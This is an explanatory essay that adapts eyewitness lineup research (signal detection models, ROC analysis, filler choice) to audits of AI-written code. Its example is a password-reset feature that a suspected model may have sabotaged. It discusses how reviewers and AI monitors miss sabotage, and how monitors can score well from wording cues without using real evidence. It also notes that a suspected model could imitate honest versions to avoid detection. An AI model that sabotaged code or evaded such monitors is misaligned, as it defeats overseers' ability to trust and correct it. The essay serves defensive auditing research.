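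Filler picks show more directly how often real witnesses are wrong. The Association for Psychological Science reports that in 11 studies covering 6,734 real lineups, 24% of witnesses picked a filler. Those witnesses made up 37% of everyone who picked someone, and the 37% doesn't include any witnesses who picked an innocent suspect.

### How to ask a reviewer about sabotage

The question "Which of these six versions is sabotaged?" has the same fault as Malpass and Devine's misleading instructions, because it implies that one version is sabotaged. Even if none of the six versions of the password-reset code is, one will still have the strangest variable names or the clumsiest handling of expired links, and a reviewer who has to pick one will probably pick that one. A more neutral wording is "One of these versions may be sabotaged, or none may be." The answer form should also list "none" alongside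 the six versions. Auditors should make both changes if they want the benefit that Malpass and Devine found.

The case for telling reviewers that sabotage is unlikely is weaker. That instruction was false in the German experiments, where half of the lineups contained a culprit, and reviewers who do many audits would eventually notice a similar falsehood. The instruction could also lead reviewers to miss more sabotage. Xu and colleagues' participants already missed more than a third of the sabotage in SHADE-Arena, although people choosing from a set may behave differently. An auditor should therefore measure both misses and false accusations before making reviewers more reluctant to accuse.

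Asking reviewers to identify the flaw as well as the version gives them an absolute standard that witnesses don't have. A reviewer who accuses version four must show where it breaks the specification, not just that it is the oddest of the six. This should reduce accusations based on comparison alone, but reviewers might then miss subtle sabotage that they suspect but can't demonstrate. The form could record such suspicions separately.

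Whoever hands over the code should not know which version came from the suspected model. Software could shuffle the versions and remove names and dates from the files, since a file name can reveal the suspect as easily as an officer's expression can. The organiser should also avoid asking a reviewer who has answered "none" to look again, unless every reviewer gets the same request. A second request can turn a rejection into an accusation even when the person making it doesn't know which version is the suspect.

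Auditors could test this by repeating Wells's experiment with code. One group of reviewers would see five honest versions and one with a planted flaw, and another group would see only the five honest ones. Suppose 54% of the first group accused the flawed version and 21% answered "none". If the 54% had really found the flaw, close to 75% of the second group (54% plus 21%) should answer "none". If the second group accused an honest version instead, the reviewers would have been choosing the most suspicious version in the set.

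## How is the ability to tell guilty from innocent measured?

Witnesses who accuse less often will make fewer false identifications, even if they are no better at recognizing the culprit. In the German experiment on stronger warnings, telling people who saw six faces that the culprit was unlikely to be there raised correct rejections from 53% to 70% but lowered correct identifications from 36% to 29%. The warning would therefore raise overall accuracy from 44.5% to 49.5% if half the lineups contained the culprit, but lower it from 36% to 29% if all of them did. Neither change in accuracy shows whether the warning affected people's ability to tell the culprit from an innocent person.

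Psychologists separate the criterion, which is how much evidence the judge requires, from discriminability, which is how far apart guilty and innocent options seem to the judge. Discriminability is written d′ ("d-prime") and measured in standard deviations. Both terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence.

### The diagnosticity ratio

For decades, lineup researchers summarised a procedure's performance with a single number:

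diagnosticity ratio = (share of culprit-present lineups in which the witness picks the culprit) ÷ (share of culprit-absent lineups in which the witness picks the innocent suspect).

In the German experiment, the ratio was 36 ÷ 12 = 3.0 with the ordinary warning and 29 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.6 with the stronger one. If half of all suspects are guilty, a ratio of 3 means a suspect the witness picks is three times as likely to be guilty as innocent. A detective who already has an identification can use the ratio to judge how far to trust it.

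The ratio is a poor guide to which procedure the police should use. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018) gives an example with invented numbers. Witnesses using procedure A pick 80% of culprits and 5% of innocent suspects, a ratio of 16. With procedure B they pick 60% and 2%, a ratio of 30, so B looks better. But the police could keep A and ask witnesses to be more certain before picking anyone. If the rates for A then fell to 65% and 2%, witnesses would identify more culprits than with B and no more innocent suspects.

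### The strongest-option model

A simple model of the judge shows why the ratio behaves like this. It resembles the witness who scores each face out of ten and picks the best one if it scores at least five, but with chance added:

1. Each innocent option gives the judge some evidence of guilt, drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The culprit's evidence comes from a normal distribution with the same spread but with mean d′.
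3. The judge finds the option with the strongest evidence.
4. If that evidence exceeds the criterion, *c*, the judge picks the option. Otherwise the judge rejects the whole set.

Suppose a reviewer is reading six versions of the password-reset code, with d′ = 2 and *c* = 1.4. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. An honest version stays below the criterion with probability Φ(1.4), or about 0.919. If all six versions are honest, the probability that the reviewer accuses one of them is

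1 − Φ(1.4)⁶ ≈ 1 − 0.603 ≈ 0.40.

The same reviewer, using the same criterion, would accuse a single honest version only 8% of the time. The rate is higher with six versions because there are six chances for an honest one to look bad.

If one of the six is sabotaged, its evidence falls below the criterion with probability Φ(1.4 − 2) = Φ(−0.6), or about 0.274. The reviewer accuses a version unless all six fall short, so the probability of an accusation is

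1 − Φ(1.4)⁵ × Φ(−0.6) ≈ 1 − 0.656 × 0.274 ≈ 0.82.

Some of these accusations land on the wrong version. To name the right one, the reviewer must find more evidence against the sabotaged version than against any of the other five, and that evidence must exceed the criterion. The probability is

∫ φ(*x* − d′) × Φ(*x*)⁵ d*x*, taken from *x* = *c* upwards,

where φ is the height of the normal curve. At each strength *x*, the formula multiplies the likelihood that the sabotaged version has that strength by the probability that all five honest versions are weaker. The total is about 0.664. That leaves 0.156 for accusations against an honest version.

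| The reviewer | One version is sabotaged | All six are honest |
|---|---|---|
| names the suspected model's version | 66.4% | 6.6% |
| names one of the five checked versions | 15.6% | 33.1% |
| answers "none" | 18.0% | 60.3% |

Reviewers make an accusation in 39.7% of honest sets. Nothing distinguishes the suspected model's version from the others in these sets, so it receives one-sixth of the accusations, which gives the suspected model a 6.6% risk of being wrongly blamed. An auditor needs both numbers, because somebody has to deal with every accusation, whichever version it is against.

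An auditor can also work backwards from test results. Yang and colleagues derive formulas that need only the rejection rates. If reviewers reject a share *A* of the honest sets and a share *P* of the sets containing sabotage, and each set has *n* options, then

*c* = Φ⁻¹(*A*^(1/*n*)) and d′ = *c* − Φ⁻¹(*P* ÷ *A*^((*n*−1)/*n*)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Entering 60.3% and 18.0% gives back a criterion of 1.4 and a d′ of 2. The formulas rely on the model's assumptions, including that the evidence about one option is independent of the evidence about the others.

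### What happens when the criterion moves

Now let the reviewer become stricter or laxer while d′ stays at 2.

| Criterion | Names the sabotaged version | Names the innocent suspect | Accuses anyone in an honest set | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.4% | 14.8% | 89% | 5 |
| 1.0 | 72.7% | 10.8% | 65% | 7 |
| 1.4 | 66.4% | 6.6% | 40% | 10 |
| 2.0 | 48.5% | 2.1% | 13% | 23 |
| 2.5 | 30.6% | 0.6% | 4% | 50 |

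The ratio rises tenfold from the first row to the last, although the reviewer is no better at telling sabotaged versions from clean ones. A company that chose its reviewers by this ratio would hire the one who fails to identify about seven in ten sabotaged versions.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of these results at once. The horizontal axis gives the share of culprit-absent sets in which the judge picks the innocent suspect, and the vertical axis gives the share of culprit-present sets in which the judge picks the culprit. Each row of the table is a point on the same curve. A stricter criterion moves the judge down the curve to the left, whereas a higher d′ lifts the whole curve. Rotello and Chen (2016) point out in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* that results with the same diagnosticity ratio lie on a straight line through the origin.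 The curves from witnesses bend, so the ratio changes along them even when discriminability doesn't.

Researchers usually test each witness only once, so they ask how confident the witness is and use the answers to plot the points on the curve. Counting only the most confident picks gives the strictest point, adding the next level of confidence gives a laxer one, and so on until every pick counts. Researchers can also give different groups instructions that encourage or discourage picking.

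Researchers compare two procedures by measuring the area under each curve. In a fair six-person lineup, the false identification rate can't exceed one in six. The curve stops there or earlier, so researchers use a partial area, measured from zero up to a false identification rate that both procedures reach. For the reviewer in the table, the area under straight lines joining the origin to the three strictest points is about 0.033, up to a false identification rate of 6.6%. Over the same range, a perfect judge would score 0.066 and a guesser 0.002.

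A procedure with a larger partial area can usually identify more culprits at the same rate of false identifications. The curves could still cross beyond the range tested. How strict witnesses should be depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the partial area doesn't measure. The choice of measure can change which procedure looks better. Showing faces one at a time seemed better when judged by the diagnosticity ratio, but *ROC analysis of eyewitness memory* (Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, 2012) found signs of the opposite.

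### The dispute over ROC analysis

A lineup ROC curve counts only whether the witness picked the suspect, so it treats filler picks and rejections alike. Wells, Smith and Smalarz (2015) object in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information* that reducing three possible answers to two categories hides what filler picks and rejections reveal about innocence. The worked example supports their objection. Filler picks are about 2.1 times as common when the suspected version is honest as when it is sabotaged, and rejections are about 3.4 times as common. Both answers are therefore evidence of innocence, but a rejection is stronger evidence.

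Rotello and Chen reply that the diagnosticity ratio merges the same two answers, so this objection gives no reason to prefer the ratio. Wixted and Mickes add that police know the fillers are innocent, so a filler pick will not get anyone convicted. They argue that if one procedure identified 80% of culprits and 5% of innocent suspects, and another identified 60% and 20%, no pattern of filler picks could justify using the second. This is a good defence when the only question is which procedure best sorts suspects, but it is less complete for an audit, where engineers have to spend time investigating accusations against honest code.

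The critics also argue that the area under the curve doesn't measure what goes on in the witness's mind. In 2016, James Lampinen simulated witnesses who had the same d′ whether they saw one face or six, and obtained different ROC curves for the two procedures. Rotello and Chen repeated the simulation with a wider range of criteria and found that the partial areas typically differed only in the fourth decimal place. Changing d′ by 1 made a far larger difference. Lampinen had used fairly lax criteria, which left out the strict end of the curve, where the two procedures look the same.

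Wixted and Mickes accept that the two measures can disagree, and they distinguish two kinds of discriminability. Empirical discriminability is how well people sort guilty suspects from innocent ones, which the area under the curve measures. Underlying, or theoretical, discriminability is how little the evidence for guilty and innocent options overlaps in the mind, which d′ measures if the model is right. In one of their simulations, d′ was 1.6 for witnesses who saw faces one at a time and 1.4 for witnesses who saw them together. But the first group's criteria varied at random, and each witness in it stopped at the first face that met their criterion. That group had the lower ROC curve despite its higher d′. Wixted and Mickes argue that police should choose the procedure with the higher curve, whatever its d′, because it identifies more culprits for the same number of false identifications.

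Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Wells, Smith and Smalarz wrote that their opponents had conceded that lineup ROC curves don't measure underlying discriminability, and Wixted and Mickes later wrote that they had never claimed the curves did. In *Distinguishing Between Investigator Discriminability and Eyewitness Discriminability*, Smith, Yang and Wells (2020) have since proposed full ROC curves that also use filler picks and rejections. They distinguish between a witness's ability to tell guilty from innocent and an investigator's ability to do so using the witness's answer.

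The distinction between empirical and underlying discriminability leaves one objection unanswered. A curve built from confidence ratings shows what would happen under a stricter criterion only if people rate their confidence by the same rule they use to choose. Yang and colleagues point out that a witness might pick the face with the strongest evidence but base her confidence on how much stronger that evidence is than the evidence for the next-best face. They cite a 2017 experiment in which confidence ratings and changes of instruction did not produce the same curve. Wixted and Mickes describe the curves from that experiment as similar though not identical. Auditors can avoid this assumption by giving separate groups of reviewers stricter and laxer instructions, but this requires more reviewers.

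### Models that keep all three answers

The German researchers' model, called a multinomial processing tree, uses all six outcomes of a lineup experiment. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, set it out in full. Besides the probabilities of detecting the culprit (*d*) and of guessing (*g*), it has a probability *b* that a witness who has detected nothing picks the suspect because he stands out. When the culprit is absent, she detects this with probability *a* and rejects the lineup. If she doesn't, she may still pick the suspect because he stands out, or guess among the *n* faces, so

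probability of picking the innocent suspect = (1 − *a*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *g*/*n*].

Researchers find the values of *a*, *b*, *d* and *g* that best reproduce the six observed rates. Winter and colleagues ran four experiments, one for each value, to check that the value changed when they altered the process it was supposed to measure. In *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*, Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022) applied the model to eight published data sets from other laboratories and found that it fitted those too. Its supporters see an advantage over ROC analysis, which *Delays reduce culprit-presence detection but do not affect guessing-based selection* (2025) criticises for producing only one performance figure. The partial area under an ROC curve can show that one procedure is better, but not whether people detected more or guessed less.

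The tree treats detection as all or nothing, whereas the strongest-option model treats evidence as a matter of degree, and this difference can change the conclusion. For the six-face lineups in the German experiment, the tree gave a lower estimate of detection under the stronger warning. The strongest-option model reproduces the rates at which people picked the culprit, and picked anyone when he was absent, with a d′ of about 1.1 in both groups and a criterion that rose from about 1.3 to 1.6. That would mean the stronger warning made people stricter without changing their discriminability. Neither interpretation is certain, and the strongest-option model ignores that the innocent suspect stood out somewhat, attracting about a quarter of the picks instead of the sixth expected by chance.

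An audit could involve both kinds of evidence. A reviewer who clicks a reset link twice and gets in both times has detected the flaw outright, as in the tree model. A reviewer who only finds the handling of expired links odd has evidence of intermediate strength. Auditors who fit only one model should be wary of treating its estimate as a direct measure of skill.

Yang and colleagues' 2025 model also uses graded evidence, but it includes the fillers. They plot the evidence against the suspect on one axis and the evidence against the strongest filler on the other. The judge's rule divides this plane into three regions, one for each possible answer. The plot helps show why a reviewer with a d′ of 2 still makes so many mistakes. Honest versions have an average score of 0, but the highest score among five of them averages 1.16. The sabotaged version averages 2, so it leads the strongest honest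 version by only 0.84 on average.

The framework can also handle evidence that is correlated across options, such as when a reviewer dislikes the design that all six versions share. It allows rules based on relative judgement too, though ROC curves may be little help in telling such rules apart. Rotello and Chen simulated witnesses who chose a face only if the evidence for it was strong enough and slightly stronger than the evidence for the next-best face. Their ROC curve was almost identical to that of simulated witnesses who only needed the evidence to be strong enough. Yang and colleagues tested their formulas on simulated data rather than on real witnesses, and they describe their more elaborate assumptions as speculative.

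### Scoring AI reviewers on matched pairs

A study of AI models that check medical records shows how much the choice of measure can matter in reviewing. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 language models notes from four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each flawed note had a correct counterpart that described the same case and differed by one sentence. For instance, the flawed note might name the wrong bacterium. The models judged each note separately, without knowing about the pairs, and the researchers matched the answers afterwards.

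The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which the model flagged the flawed note and cleared the correct one. A model that tosses a coin for each note gets both right 25% of the time, and one that flags every note scores zero.

A model that flags every note does much better on F1, a common measure that combines the share of flawed notes a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. If half the notes are flawed, its F1 is two-thirds. On the main English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest both-correct rates.

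Across the four test sets, 13 of the 15 models averaged below 25%. The table lists five of them, with an approximate d′ calculated from their average rates. For notes judged one at a time, d′ is Φ⁻¹(share of flawed notes flagged) − Φ⁻¹(share of correct notes flagged).

| Model | Flawed notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Both-correct rate | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 0.54 |
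| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% | 0.55 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 43.4% | 65.0% | 20.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 83.5% | 27.8% | 17.0% | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.11 |

The 15 models are fairly small, and hospitals can run them on their own computers. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tried only on the main English set, scored 42.3% on it, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

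The both-correct rate reveals when a model flags nearly everything, but it doesn't isolate discriminability either. It can't exceed the lower of the two rates beside it in the table, so an extreme criterion lowers it. Qwen 3-4B has some ability to tell the notes apart but flags far too many of them, so its d′ is higher than UltraMedical 8B's while its both-correct rate is lower. A both-correct rate below 25% therefore doesn't prove that a model can't tell flawed notes from correct ones.

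The models also got both notes right less often than their separate rates would predict. If success on the two notes were independent, the both-correct rate would equal the product of the two rates, but on average it was only 73% of that. The notes in a pair share all but one sentence, so whatever made a model suspicious of one probably made it suspicious of the other.

Even when told to answer "no error" if the evidence was ambiguous, at least 13 of the 15 models scored below 25%. But seven went from flagging most notes to flagging fewer than 40% on at least one test set. Like a warning to a witness, the instruction mainly changed how readily the models flagged errors.

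Zhang and Beheshti also asked the models to quote their evidence. In about 70% of the pairs from the main English set where a model flagged both notes, it quoted the flawed sentence from the flawed note. In 38% of these pairs, it also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note and called that an error too. So a reviewer who points to the right line of code hasn't necessarily recognised the sabotage, and should also have to say what the line does wrong.

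Auditors could build matched sets of code in the same way. One set would contain five honest versions and a sabotaged one, and the other would contain the same six versions with the flaw repaired. Different people should judge the two sets, since anyone who saw both could spot the change. A pair would count as a success only if the sabotaged version was named in the first set and the answer to the second was "none". Reviewers with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1.4 would succeed on about 40% of pairs (0.664 × 0.603). Pure guessing would succeed on at most about 4%, and only if the guessers picked a version in half the sets and answered "none" in the rest.

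## How should the honest comparison outputs be chosen?

A lineup with poor fillers lets a witness find the suspect by elimination. If the witness described a man with a goatee and the suspect is the only one of the six who has one, anybody who has heard the description can pick him out. In the Uriah Courtney lineup, someone guessing from the description would have had only three faces to choose from. Psychologists call a lineup fair if every filler fits the description, and biased if the suspect stands out.

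Fillers also absorb some of the mistaken picks that would otherwise fall on an innocent suspect, which researchers call filler siphoning.

Carlson and Carlson (2025), in *Eyewitness Identification*, summarise 22 experiments with 129,479 participants, most of them online. Participants typically read about a crime, saw the culprit's face, watched an unrelated video for a few minutes, and then viewed a fair lineup, a biased lineup or a showup. They conclude that police should always prefer fair lineups to showups. They also found that lineups of three faces worked as well as lineups of six, nine or twelve, and that the procedure mattered much less when people had seen the culprit well.

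Figures from the same research group show how much the results vary. In *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025) let people study a face for one or five seconds before the test. The table lists correct identifications before the slash and false identifications after it.

| Experiment and viewing time | Showup | Biased lineup | Fair lineup |
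|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, one second | 75% / 10% | 81% / 23% | 78% / 10% |
| Experiment 1, five seconds | 85% / 12% | 88% / 18% | 84% / 13% |
| Experiment 2, one second | 71% / 19% | 69% / 19% | 77% / 13% |
| Experiment 2, five seconds | 78% / 16% | 79% / 17% | 82% / 17% |

In the top row, the biased lineup more than doubled false identifications compared with the fair one, but raised correct identifications by only three percentage points. In the bottom row, the biased lineup made almost no difference. The fair lineup clearly beat the showup only in Experiment 2, after a one-second view.

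Fillers also have a drawback that the top row doesn't show. When the culprit was absent, people picked someone from 31% of the fair lineups but accused the suspect in only 10% of the showups. Two-thirds of the lineup picks were fillers, so the innocent suspect was picked no more often than in a showup. But most of the people who picked a filler would have accused no one if there had been no fillers. An auditor who adds honest versions to a code review should therefore expect more accusations of honest code in total, even if the suspected model is blamed no more often.

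### Do fillers improve judgement or only absorb mistakes?

Researchers on both sides of the dispute over ROC curves accept that fair lineups usually beat showups, but they disagree about why. Wells, Smith and Smalarz credit siphoning, in which fillers draw picks away from the suspect. Fillers should draw more picks from an innocent suspect than from a guilty one, because the culprit matches the witness's memory better. Wixted and Mickes think seeing similar faces together also makes witnesses better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

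The strongest-option model shows what siphoning can do without any such improvement. The reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1.4, shown only the suspected model's version, accuses it 73% of the time if it is sabotaged and 8.1% of the time if it is honest. Adding five honest versions lowers those figures to 66% and 6.6%. The fillers absorb 18% of the false accusations and only 9% of the correct ones, as Wells and his colleagues would expect. But a reviewer who saw the suspected version alone could reach the same 6.6% by raising the criterion to about 1.5, and would still catch 69% of the sabotage. In this model, a slightly stricter reviewer without fillers does at least as well as a reviewer with them.

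Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed simulation in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (2017). They represented each face as 100 features and simulated 10,000 witnesses at a time. Each witness remembered about 30% of the culprit's features correctly. When the innocent suspect and the fillers shared 30% of the culprit's features, showups and lineups produced the same ROC curve. When they shared 75%, lineups did better than showups, but lineups of twelve faces did no better than lineups of three. The advantage of lineups was also too small to match results from real witnesses. The simulation came close to those results only when the researchers let each witness's criterion vary at random, which helped because it harmed showups more than lineups.

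Some of these researchers had already argued that lineups improve discriminability, so they were not neutral. Still, their simulation makes it unlikely that siphoning is the whole explanation.

### Features that every option shares

Wixted and Mickes call their explanation diagnostic feature detection. A feature that every face in the lineup shares can't help the witness pick out the culprit, so the witness should ignore it. Seeing the faces together shows the witness which features they share.

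Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, work through the arithmetic. Suppose the witness remembers 20 of the culprit's features, and her description mentioned five of them. The culprit matches all 20. Each filler matches the five in the description and none of the others. The witness adds up the matches, and each feature she considers contributes random noise with a variance of 1. The culprit leads each filler by 15 matches, so

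d′ = 15 ÷ √20 ≈ 3.35 if she counts every feature, and

d′ = 15 ÷ √15 ≈ 3.87 if she ignores the five that everyone shares.

The guilty suspect's lead is the same whether or not the witness counts the shared features, but ignoring them removes some of the noise. At a showup, she has no fillers to show her which features to ignore. If the police arrested a suspect because he had a goatee, guilty and innocent suspects are equally likely to have one. But in a biased lineup where only the suspect has a goatee, it misleadingly seems to be strong evidence against him.

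Colloff, Wade and Strange tested this in *Unfair lineups don't just make witnesses choose more often*, using culprits with distinctive facial marks. In some lineups only the suspect had the mark, and in others the researchers covered it, blurred it or copied it onto every face. When only the suspect had it, witnesses picked the suspect more often and the fillers less often, and they became worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Carlson, Hemby and colleagues (2021) also found support for the theory in an experiment with 19,414 people, reported in *Testing encoding specificity and the diagnostic feature-detection theory of eyewitness identification*.

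How witnesses discount shared features is less clear. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, tracked the eye movements of 100 students as they looked for faces they had studied. In some lineups, the researchers gave every face the culprit's eyes, nose or mouth. The students identified the culprit more often in these lineups but did not look at the shared feature any less. The researchers suggest that the culprit may have stood out because the feature suited his face best. Every lineup contained the culprit and the students had to choose someone, so the experiment can't show how shared features affect false identifications.

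The theory suggests that honest versions can show a reviewer what is normal. Suppose the doubtful model's code keeps used reset links in the database for a day before deleting them. A reviewer who saw only that version might find this suspicious. If several honest versions do the same, the reviewer can look elsewhere.

### Fit the description or resemble the suspect?

Police can choose fillers who fit the witness's description, or go further and choose people who look like the suspect. The more the fillers resemble the suspect, the less the suspect stands out. But if all six faces were nearly identical, even a witness with a good memory could not identify the culprit. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019) found in *Lineup fairness* that accuracy fell when computer-generated faces became too alike, and that fillers who fitted the description worked better than fillers who resembled the suspect.

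In 2021, Colloff and colleagues measured the effect of resemblance among fillers who all fitted the description. Participants watched a video of a man stealing a laptop from an office, played Tetris for five minutes, and then clicked one of six faces or a "Not Present" button. To choose the faces, the researchers kept the 328 of 529 prison photographs that fitted other people's descriptions of the thief. They used one face of average resemblance to the thief as the innocent suspect and sorted the rest by people's similarity ratings.

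In Experiment 1, which had 10,559 participants over three runs, the researchers sorted the fillers by their resemblance to the suspect in the lineup, whether he was guilty or innocent. In Experiment 2, which had 9,173 participants, they sorted the fillers by their resemblance to the thief, even when the suspect in the lineup was innocent.

| Resemblance of fillers | Exp. 1: picked the culprit | Exp. 1: picked the innocent suspect | Exp. 2: picked the culprit | Exp. 2: picked the innocent suspect |
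|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64% | 5% | 62% | 10% |
| Medium | 61% | 5% | 59% | 5% |
| High | 52% | 5% | 49% | 3% |

Police can use only the method of Experiment 1, because they don't know what the culprit looks like unless he is the suspect. In that experiment, using fillers who looked unlike the suspect raised the rate of correct identifications by 12 percentage points without increasing false ones. In Experiment 2, using such fillers tripled false identifications.

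Suppose, for example, that there are five equally common eye colours, the culprit's eyes are blue, and the description did not mention them. An innocent suspect has blue eyes with probability 1/5, so a filler with the same eye colour as the suspect does too. A filler with a different eye colour can have blue eyes only if the suspect does not (probability 4/5), and blue is then one of four possible colours, so the probability is 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5. Making fillers unlike an innocent suspect therefore doesn't make them any less like the culprit, and they still protect the suspect. If the suspect is the culprit, the witness is less likely to pick a filler who looks unlike him in his place.

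This protection holds on average, but in the researchers' simulations, an innocent suspect who happens to look a lot like the culprit is at greater risk when the fillers don't look like him. The gain in discriminability was also modest. In Experiment 1, the partial area under the ROC curve was 0.023 with low resemblance and 0.020 with high resemblance, and the differences were not statistically significant in any single run.

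### Testing a lineup on people who saw nothing

To check whether a lineup is fair, police or researchers can show it to mock witnesses, people who never saw the crime, and ask them to pick the suspect, sometimes after giving them the description of the culprit. In a fair lineup of six, mock witnesses pick the suspect about one time in six. If they pick him much more often, they are identifying him by something other than memory.

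Menne and colleagues used this test in 2023 to study a problem for German police, who must by law alter filler photographs so that nobody can recognise the people in them. One way is to blend two faces into one, but this can leave shadows and blurred edges that the suspect's photograph does not have. The researchers told 753 mock witnesses that the suspect might stand out. The witnesses picked him 47.5% of the time when the fillers were blended faces and 25% of the time when they were ordinary photographs. Guessing would have succeeded 17% of the time, so even the ordinary lineups were not perfectly fair.

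People who had seen the crime were less sensitive to the blending. When urged to choose someone and to look for a photograph that stood out, they picked the innocent suspect from 23% of culprit-absent lineups with blended fillers and 17% of those with ordinary fillers. Under normal instructions, the rates were 13% with blended fillers and 14% with ordinary ones. The mock-witness test can therefore detect a clue that real witnesses would not use.

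A code reviewer is probably more like a mock witness in this respect. The reviewer has to find the version that doesn't belong, and may compare six files line by line to do it. An organiser should take it seriously if mock reviewers can spot the suspected model's version from its comments or layout.

### The closest experiment with AI

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports the nearest AI counterpart to a lineup experiment, with programs as the judges. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models. The first turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model being monitored, into a short explanation in English. The second turns the explanation back into numbers, and developers train both models so that these numbers resemble the original activation. Denamganaï asked whether a monitor that reads the explanation can tell a true account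 of what the monitored model was processing from a false one.

The lineups came from real chatbot conversations. A language model wrote a sentence or two that was true of a conversation, such as what the user had asked for. It then edited this account to make up to eight false versions, changing one or two claims in each and keeping the length and style. The monitor had to find the true account, which reverses the roles in a police lineup. Every lineup contained a true account, and the monitor could not answer "none".

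A monitor's score is the average share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. But a monitor might beat 0.5 without using any evidence, for instance if the editing left the rivals sounding slightly odd. Denamganaï therefore ran every monitor again on the same lineups with evidence from a different conversation. The score it got this way is its floor, and

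gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor).

A gain of zero means the right evidence helped no more than the wrong evidence, and a gain of 100% means the right evidence produced a perfect ranking. The table gives results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The last column gives the gain after Denamganaï reworded the true account but not the rival accounts.

| Monitor | Score | Floor | Gain | Gain after rewording |
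|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the conversation | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Autoencoder's second model, reading the explanation | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Simple statistical model reading the activation | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The explanations left out most of what separated true accounts from false ones. A language model reading the explanations did better with Gemma-3-12B, another open model, but its gain was still only about 25%. The near-perfect scores from reading the conversation are partly due to how Denamganaï selected the rivals, keeping only those that another language model rejected when reading the same conversation.

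Poorly matched fillers made the language model reading the explanations look far more capable. It scored 0.857 when the fillers were true accounts of other conversations, instead of 0.615. The lineups also often gave away the answer. A reconstruction model from a different autoencoder scored 0.721 on the reworded lineups, the best of any monitor that didn't read the conversation. But its floor was 0.699, so almost all of its apparent skill came from differences in wording.

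The floor works like a mock-witness test for programs, and it can miss some clues. In another experiment, monitors had to say whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï determined the truth by asking the same question without the hint. On one set of questions, a monitor that blamed the hint whenever it pointed to a wrong answer would score 0.82 without using any information about the model. Swapping the evidence did not reveal this shortcut because it also removed the question. Denamganaï had to build sets in which every hint was wrong, which made the shortcut useless.

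All of these monitors were programs, including the language models used in place of human readers. The experiment shows how a set of options can reveal the correct answer, but not how often people would notice.

### Choosing honest versions of the code

For the password-reset feature, the counterpart of the witness's description is the specification. The six versions may differ from one another in many ways, provided that nothing except sabotage sets the suspected version apart from the rest. The lineup research and Denamganaï's results suggest some rules, although nobody has tested them on reviewers:

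- All six versions answer the same specification, under the same limits on time and tools.
- The honest versions are independent attempts at the task. Editing the suspected model's version to make fillers could copy its sabotage into them.
- Their length, comments, naming style and visible quality cover the same range as the suspected version's. Running all six through one automatic formatter removes differences in layout.
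- If the suspected version has a harmless oddity, such as an unusual software library, some of the honest versions have it too.

The last rule is like giving every face in a lineup the suspect's scar. Carlson and Carlson suggest varying the scar a little from face to face. Each honest version should likewise use the unusual library a little differently, since a passage pasted into all six might fit naturally only in the version it came from.

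Colloff and colleagues' advice to use fillers who look unlike the suspect may not carry over to AI audits. A filler who resembles the culprit shares the features the witness is looking for, whereas an honest version can match a sabotaged one in everything except the flaw. If the honest versions were near-copies of the sabotaged one, the flaw would stand out as the only difference. But if the suspected version were honest, any harmless difference would stand out just as clearly. Using independent attempts at the task as the honest versions avoids this problem.

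Trusted models could write the honest versions from the specification, much as police could generate filler faces from a description. Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*, tested generated fillers with 766 participants, after discarding any image with obvious faults. When people saw all six faces together, they picked the innocent suspect in 5% of culprit-absent lineups with generated fillers and 10% of those with real photographs. Code from a trusted model might still have a recognisable style, so using several models would be better. Matching gets harder if the suspected model learns to imitate the honest versions.

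Organisers could check their sets by giving mock reviewers the six versions with the specification for a different task and asking them to pick the suspected model's version. That version should be one that engineers have already found to be honest, because spotting real sabotage would not show that the set is unfair. If the set is fair, about 10 of 60 mock reviewers should pick correctly by luck, and the chance that 16 or more will do so is less than one in 20.

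### The cost of verifying the fillers

One objection is that engineers who can establish that five versions are honest could skip the lineup and check the suspected version with a fifth of the effort. Police do not have this problem because a filler's identity is enough to show he is innocent, and the same is true of a filler fingerprint from someone who was never at the scene. But even a trusted programmer's code may contain an accidental bug.

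If the honest versions are only lightly checked, a sizeable share of sets can include one with a serious flaw. If each honest version has a 2% chance of containing such a flaw, about 10% of sets with five honest versions contain at least one. If the chance is 10%, about 41% of sets do. A reviewer who picked a filler, meaning one of the honest versions, would then often have found a real flaw, so the organisers would need to investigate the pick before counting it as a mistake.

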